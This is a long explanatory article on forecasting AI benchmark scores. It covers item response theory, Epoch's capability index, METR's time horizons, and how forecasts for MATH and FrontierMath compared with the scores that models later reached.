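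Their data came from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and about 2,400 more that they tested themselves. The table gives the estimated boundary for models whose pretraining used 10^24 FLOP and shows how well boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
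| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Exceeded the earliest boundary too often |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9% | Boundary kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

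To test the boundaries over time, Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and calculated the share of the next period's models that fell below it. On the four stable benchmarks, this share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That test is easier to pass than it sounds. The boundary is meant to have 98% of models below it, so the actual share can be at most 2 points too high. If the share is 2 points too low, 4% of the new models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. A flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the test to amounts of compute that the older models already covered, so it doesn't test forecasts for models larger than any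 in the data. The results are still good evidence that the relation between compute and score changed little over a few months on four benchmarks.

On MATH, by contrast, new models kept exceeding the old boundary, mostly those with a lot of pretraining compute. In a separate fit based on parameters and release date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases probably comes from training models of the same size on much more text.

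Post-training likely explains the difference. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so further training had little to add, but they scored far below it on MATH and IFEval. Pretraining compute doesn't include post-training, so forecasts based on it alone will underestimate future scores on any test that post-training improves.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the first three capability factors explained about 95% of the variation in their data, close to Ruan and colleagues' result, but only the first factor rose steadily with compute. This supports summarising the effect of scale with one number per model.

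### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory is a standard way to estimate such a number. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a test taker with ability θ gets an item right is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here z is the item's difficulty and d its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a large slope, the chance rises quickly as ability passes the difficulty. The simpler one-parameter form, or Rasch model, gives every item the same slope. The forecaster observes only the results and estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.

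The method can treat a whole benchmark as an item and its score as the chance of success. Suppose four models have abilities of 105, 120, 135 and 150, and take three benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Benchmark A (difficulty 110) | Benchmark B (difficulty 130) | Benchmark C (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 27% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 120 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 135 | 99.3% | 73% | 5% |
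| 150 | nearly 100% | 98% | 50% |

No benchmark separates all four models well. The last two models score near 100% on A, and the first two score near zero on C. The second model has informative scores on both A and B. Its 88% on A puts A's difficulty 10 points below the model's ability, and its 12% on B puts B's difficulty 10 points above it, so B is 20 points harder than A. The third model's scores link B to C in the same way. These overlaps put all the models on one scale, including pairs that share no informative test. The ability estimate therefore keeps changing even when scores on a single benchmark are stuck at zero or 100%.

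The scale can also help forecast a jump in scores. Ability rises by 15 points from each model to the next, so after three models a forecaster would expect the fourth to reach 150. If C's difficulty is 150, the forecast score on C is 50%, even though the first three models scored only about 0%, 0.2% and 5% on it.

The weak point of the forecast is the estimate of C's difficulty because, as with curves that convert loss to a score, a single low result cannot determine both the position and the slope. If the slope were 0.1, the third model's score of 5% would put the difficulty at about 165, and the forecast for the fourth model would be 18%. Until a model scores above zero, the results provide only a lower limit on the difficulty, so the forecaster can predict how capable the next model will be but not whether that will be enough for C.

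### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the approach behind the index. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one item. The fit uses only the scores and assumes nothing about how ability depends on compute or release date.

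A benchmark's slope determines how sharply its score rises with ECI. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well but stops being useful sooner as models improve. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ECI on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

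Predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if the whole scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Their scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because scores near the ends contain little information about ability. If a new model scores near the maximum on most current benchmarks, Epoch cannot place it on the index until someone builds harder benchmarks and tests enough models on them.

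Ho and colleagues use the estimated abilities over time to make simple forecasts and to look for sudden accelerations. A single number has limits for this purpose. Epoch says that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more able than they are. Developers may also report results selectively. Epoch reduces this problem by including its own tests and independent rankings, where unflattering results also appear.

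### Ability as a function of compute

The ECI leaves compute out of the fit. Truong and colleagues add it back and work with single questions. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, θ = a log C + b, and they forecast a benchmark score by averaging the item response formula over all its questions:

score = average of 1/(1 + e^(−d(a log C + b − z)))

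Each question has its own slope d and difficulty z. The method resembles a two-step fit with ability in place of loss. The shape of the benchmark's overall curve follows from the spread of difficulties, so it does not have to be assumed.

Truong and colleagues used results from 6,612 checkpoints to estimate the difficulty of 37,682 questions in ten benchmarks. Once the difficulties are known, about 50 well-chosen questions are enough to place a new model on the scale. The researchers also replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability a model assigns to the correct option. In simulations, calibrating the questions took as few as two models with these probabilities, and 30 to 60 times as many with right-or-wrong marks.

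An ability estimated on one benchmark can also predict the score on another that measures the same ability. This is useful for an outsider, who can calibrate a test on public models and then forecast the next model in a series. But a and b are still specific to each series, as they are in Ruan and colleagues' work, so the outsider needs at least two models from the series with known training compute, which developers of the most capable models often don't disclose.

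### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty without using any AI results. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method in these terms.

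For example, with a horizon of 4 hours and β = 0.6, a model would succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

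Human time has a large advantage over estimated difficulty because METR can time people on a task that no AI has ever completed, which places the task on the scale before any model makes progress on it. But using human time requires the extra assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video understanding.

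The task times are rough. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite, it had no valid human time, so it used an expert's estimate. METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

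A steady trend on this scale gives a simple forecast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At these rates, a 5-hour horizon would grow in a year to 17, 20 or 33 hours, so the choice of past period can nearly double the forecast.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice on January 14, 2026. The best model measured so far was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

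METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on February 20. After correcting a fitting mistake in early March, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast already seemed much too low. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of over 100 hours.

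The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than 12 times the lower, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, which would take 16 months at the 2025 rate. The lower end was barely above the earlier estimate for Opus 4.5. Understanding AI explains that the interval was so wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the suite. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people over 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably, which left few failures to set an upper limit.

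Cotra therefore based the change of mind on more than the headline figure. The count of solved tasks was direct evidence that the suite was nearly saturated. Cotra also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. These projects would take a person weeks or months, although the agents had unusually precise specifications.

### What METR has measured since

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours on the suite was unreliable. The old tasks therefore could not reliably show whether a model had reached Cotra's original median of 24 hours.

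METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

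If a working week means about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the result is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess of over 100 hours. The January forecast was clearly too low. The March guess may have been too high, though the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between the two dates.

The update also found that models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week describes tasks whose results a program can check, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting performance on work that depends on judgment.

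### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

The item response formula shows the difficulty. With a common slope d, let u = e^(dθ) and v = e^(dz). The formula then becomes

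P = u/(u + v)

This version makes exactly the same predictions for every model and item, so no set of scores could show which scale is right. But progress that adds a fixed number of points per year on the first scale multiplies ability by a fixed factor per year on the second. The ECI and METR's horizon differ in this way. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so progress that is linear in points would be exponential in hours.

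Smaller modelling choices also change the estimates. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve for Opus 4.6 and found that the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a developer could train on, cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR rescored Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this would be a strictly better performance. The model had actually failed a few easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The choice of tasks often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and METR still considers it a larger source of error than the choice of curve.

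The blog post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism, that the assumed logistic curve shapes the trend in horizons. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They refitted METR's data for 26 models, allowing a curved relation. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, their version predicted success better by all 12 of their measures. The correction mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, and the estimates for the strongest models barely changed.

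Epoch accepts that the numbers on its scale are arbitrary but argues that comparisons between models are still meaningful. It says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The claim about 10-point gains holds only if one accepts the logistic formula as the definition of a unit. Measured acceleration depends on the scale. For example, METR's finding, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is based on Anthropic's own capability index, and the same models would show no acceleration on a suitably stretched scale.

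In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all the task lengths by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

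The units matter less to a forecaster who only wants a benchmark score, because stretching the scale moves a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty together and leaves the predicted score the same. The units matter when the forecaster extends a trend in time, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Past data can help the forecaster choose a scale. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential trend fitted much better than the other two.

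A trend that fits one set of tasks well may be a poor guide to others. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is strong evidence against reading a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence against the capability scale, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work and warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs.

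Forecasts are also uncertain for longer tasks. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the nearly straight relation between human time and AI difficulty should continue beyond that. Cotra doubts that very long tasks pose a separate kind of difficulty, since people usually divide a project of several months into parts that different workers can do. If AI agents can do the same, their horizon could rise very quickly once they can handle the largest part that cannot be divided. If the relation instead becomes steeper, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising at the same rate.

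## Forecasting FrontierMath and MATH scores from a low start

A capability scale is useful only when some benchmarks already separate the models. A forecaster has much less evidence when the only benchmark is one on which the best model solves almost nothing. Two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, started this way, and people recorded forecasts for both as the scores rose.

### What a score near zero rules out

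Suppose a model fails all n problems on a test. If its true success rate on problems of that kind is p, the chance of failing them all is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is 5.8% for a test of 50 problems and 1.0% for a test of 300.

The forecaster has to assume a curve to turn that limit into a date. One simple assumption is that all the problems are equally difficult and the score follows the item response formula with a slope of 1. Let x be the model's ability minus the difficulty, in logistic units. The score is 50% when x is zero, and each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A rate of 5.8% puts x at −2.8, and a rate of 1.0% puts it at −4.6. If ability grows by one unit a quarter, a model that fails all 300 problems is at least 4.6 quarters away from scoring 50%. It could be 10 or 100 quarters away, because a zero score sets no lower limit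 on x. A larger test would not help much, since failing 3,000 problems would delay the earliest date by only 2.3 more quarters.

A single solved problem still leaves a model's true solve rate very uncertain. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, by solving one problem out of 48. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, a range of 5.5 logistic units. At one unit a quarter, that is well over a year of progress. Connection errors also made the measurement less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, they affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and most such attempts counted as wrong.

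### One logistic unit a quarter

The table shows a series of models whose ability grows by one unit every quarter. The third column is for a test where all the problems are equally difficult. The last column is for the same models on a test where a third of the problems are four units easier and another third are four units harder.

| Quarter | Ability minus average difficulty | Score, equal difficulty | Straight line through the first two scores | Score, wide spread of difficulty |
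|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 26% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 4.1% | 33% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | 5.2% | 41% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 73% | 7.4% | 59% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | 8.6% | 67% |

The straight line predicts less than 9% for the eighth quarter, when the true score is 88%, although progress in ability never sped up.

Knowing the right curve would fix this only if the early scores were accurate. On a test of 300 problems, the first two scores correspond to about 2 and 5 correct answers, and a logistic curve through those counts predicts 81% for the eighth quarter. With 3 and 4 correct answers it predicts 7%, and with 1 and 7 it predicts nearly 100%. Ordinary luck could produce any of these pairs, so the forecast is useless. In the third and fourth quarters the models solve about 14 and 36 problems, which gives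 a forecast of 89%. Counts of 16 and 34 would give 77%, and counts of 12 and 38 would give 96%, so waiting half a year makes the forecast fairly good.

Forecasting is much easier when the problems vary widely in difficulty, because progress appears on the easy ones long before a model can solve the hard ones. The score in the last column starts at 9% and never rises by more than 9 points in a quarter. A straight line through its first two values predicts 66% for the eighth quarter, which is almost exactly right.

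### MATH and the last day of June 2022

Jacob Steinhardt's research group created MATH, a set of contest problems for which the model has to write its own answers. In August 2021 the group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first of these forecasts with the results.

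The best score on MATH at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, far in the tail of their distribution. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%, also in the far tail. Their forecasts were somewhat too low on a video benchmark and somewhat too high on a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate attacks.

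The forecasters misjudged the speed of progress on MATH, not the shape of the curve. They predicted that the score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, a gain of 0.67 in logistic units. They also predicted just over 50% for 2025, which is about 2.7 units above the starting score over four years, or again about 0.67 a year. Their forecasts therefore lay close to a steady S-shaped curve, but the score rose in one year by about as much as they had predicted for four.

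Nearly all of that came from one model, Google's Minerva, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The best published score depends on whether anyone has seriously attempted the benchmark, as well as on what the technology allows. According to a comment under Steinhardt's post, the only earlier results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning. Google had further trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

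Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. The limit probably didn't matter much for MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made without it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 score without the limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

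In a tournament that Karger and colleagues organised in 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best score passed 55% within a year. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had not yet taken Minerva into account. Their later forecasts were much higher.

Forecasts for the following year were better. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the distribution Steinhardt had published in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also checked the reasoning behind that forecast. The forecast had listed several possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them happened, but it had left out that larger models also train on more data. Forecasters can itemise improvements like this once a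 score has moved, because each earlier improvement gives some idea of how much the next one will raise the score.

The question's rules also affected which scores counted. One method would have added about 10 points but had used training data that the rules excluded. GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3% soon afterwards, but the benchmark's creators do not allow calculators. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the end of 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus closed that question with a community median of 95%, but by then forecasters could see almost the whole rise in scores.

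### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the test. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and it gets a point only if the answer is exactly right. The original test had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and in July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. Epoch published 12 problems as examples and scores models on the others.

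The best score at the start was 2.0%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table gives later scores, mostly from Epoch's own tests.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | 25% | not yet available |
| July 2025 | Best at Tier 4's launch | | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5; GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 | 29% | 13% |
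| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected test | Best score; GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 | 94% | 97.6% |

The October Tier 4 score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the March scores from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the June scores from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the score at Tier 4's launch and the 97.6% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the 97.6% to 98%. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 scored problems, so 97.6% means the model missed one.

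The rise on Tier 4 took 14 months and covered about 6.6 logistic units, or roughly 1.4 per quarter. Scores for Anthropic's models rose more abruptly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, a few months before Fable 5 scored 88%.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The experts gave a 10% chance by 2027. Several mentioned solve rates below 10% on Tier 4, and some treated the low score as evidence of how far AI still had to go. A year later a model had solved nearly all of Tier 4. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI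 also seems to have solved one of the prize problems that September, though formal validation could take several years.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Todd also scored a set of personal forecasts from the preceding 18 months. Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. The best model had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 the score was 94%. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also too low. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

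Other forecasts for FrontierMath were too high.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 66% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Manifold, July 2025 | 55% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2025 | 70% in the first half of 2026 | 87% in June, corrected test |
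| Manifold, May 2026 | Tier 4 most likely at 60% to 70% by the end of 2026 | 97.6% by September |

The Metaculus figure is the median of 15 forecasts on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024). The middle half of the combined distribution ran from 52% to 78%, well above the result. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, also overestimated the score. In February 2025, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more. It had replaced an older market because o3 had already made that market's answer ranges too low. In July, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025* still implied an average of 55%.

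These forecasters had just seen the score go from 2% to 25% in one step. In logistic units, that step was larger than the whole rise over the following year, from 25% to 41%. Todd's forecast came after about eight months of that slower progress and was much too low. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the most recent rate of progress would continue, although few of them recorded their reasons.

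The 421 people who answered the survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did much better. Their median forecast was within a point of the result. Their other forecasts were less exact. For example, they expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the result was 80.9%. Some had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, but the score was already 72% when many respondents answered, which is past the steepest part.

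### Separating the causes

Some of the misses come from thinking in percentage points. Todd admits not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This rule, that each doubling represents equal progress, holds only for low scores. On a logistic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents the same progress as one from 10% to 18.5%, or from 50% to 67%.

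Todd's larger error was underestimating the speed of progress. The two forecasts, 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, are 4.2 logistic units apart, which implies progress of about one unit a year. The best score rose by 3.2 units between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last, so many of the forecasts were a compromise between the faster trend and the slower one before it.

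Changes to the test also contributed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version the next month, and the final share of faulty problems was 42%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Epoch says every model scored higher on the new version but their ranking hardly changed.

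These counts limit how much the corrections can explain. If no model could have got credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old test was about 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would then mean it had solved 87% of the sound problems, the same as Fable 5's score in June. Its 38% on Tier 4 would mean it had solved about 60% of the sound problems, so at least 28 points of the rise to 88% would still be real improvement. The corrections probably had a smaller effect than this, because models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once by October 2025, and they are unlikely to have solved every sound one by then.

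Even with the largest possible correction, Todd's forecast was far too slow. The 40% at the end of 2025 would become 70% of the sound problems, and the rise from there to 94% is 1.9 logistic units in nine months, more than twice the speed the forecast implied. The score on the uncorrected test also passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early.

The Manifold forecast for Tier 4 is harder to judge. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more at only 4%. Such a score may have been impossible on the old test, but the market's rules allowed a new version of similar difficulty to count, so traders were also betting on whether Epoch would fix the test. Metaculus annulled its own Tier 4 question, as its page *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* shows.

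New methods are the hardest cause to isolate. The biggest single step on FrontierMath, from 2% to 24% or 25% (about 2.7 logistic units), came with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. But OpenAI ran that test itself, and Epoch says OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computation per problem or a different set of problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's score for a smaller model, o3-mini, as 32% and Epoch's as 11%, a gap of 1.3 units. If o3's score benefited as much, about half of its step came from how OpenAI ran the test.

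Nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without reasoning training on these problems, so we can't tell from published results how much that training contributed. New methods and faster progress are also not fully separate causes, because the trend in the best score already includes the effect of earlier methods. Forecasters need to judge whether new methods will arrive faster or raise scores more than earlier ones did.

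There is little evidence for another explanation, that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and many of the solutions, but Epoch withholds some. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI has and 55% on those OpenAI has not seen. Neither difference is statistically significant, though with only 20 unseen problems, the Tier 4 comparison could detect only a large advantage. A model from Anthropic, which has no such access, also reached 88%.

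### Partial credit and easier problems

Partial credit can show progress while exact scores are at zero, as it did for arithmetic, but it suits FrontierMath less well. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, and a number with most of its digits right is usually no closer to a solution than a random one. Graders could give credit for correct steps, but they would need a marking scheme for each problem, and a model may write the standard first steps of a proof without being close to finishing it.

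Easier problems help more with forecasting, provided that progress on them goes with progress on the hard ones. Epoch tested the same models on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and on the harder Tier 4, which allows a direct check. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4, a gap of about one logistic unit. The gap was half a unit for GPT-5.4 Pro and had disappeared for Fable 5. A forecaster who assumed in November 2025 that the gap would stay at one unit would have predicted that a model scoring 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 would score 72% on Tier 4. The actual score was 88%, so the forecast would have been 16 points too low, but far better than any forecast based on Tier 4's first scores alone.

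The gap may have closed partly by chance, since a score on 48 problems is uncertain by 6 or 7 points, and partly because the corrections affected the two parts differently. Combining many tests reduces both kinds of error. Epoch now calculates a version of its capability index from mathematics benchmarks only. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra the record score of 170.

The history of other benchmarks can also help forecasters. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post noted that LAMBADA scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release, and suggested collecting such cases to see how often scores on new benchmarks jump. Such a collection would have justified a much wider distribution for MATH than the one that put 50.3% in the far tail, though it would not have shown when scores would rise.

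### Many samples per problem

Repeated sampling, which OpenAI used for its coding forecast, can detect success rates too low to appear in a single run. Guessing almost never gives the right answer on FrontierMath, so even one success is informative. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 scored problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

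| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the one before, so Burnham estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. Burnham then found that 57% of the problems had been solved by some model in at least one run Epoch had on file, and estimated that repeating all those runs endlessly would raise this to less than 70%. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, that left about 20% out of reach for the models of October 2025. Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 87% in ordinary testing.

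The estimate was a ceiling for models that already existed, so the later score does not contradict it. But the ceiling was a poor guide to how the next models would score. Some of the problems that looked out of reach were probably just faulty, since the later review found errors in 42% of problems, not 10%. Others may have been almost within reach. Burnham gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. As with the ten-token sums, the model would solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it got each step right 90% of the time, it would succeed in 35% of attempts.

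As a check, Burnham took ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it failed every time. Even if all ten had been of the kind in the example, there would have been a 38% chance of all the runs failing. New tools also led to solutions that resampling had not produced. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the collection that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

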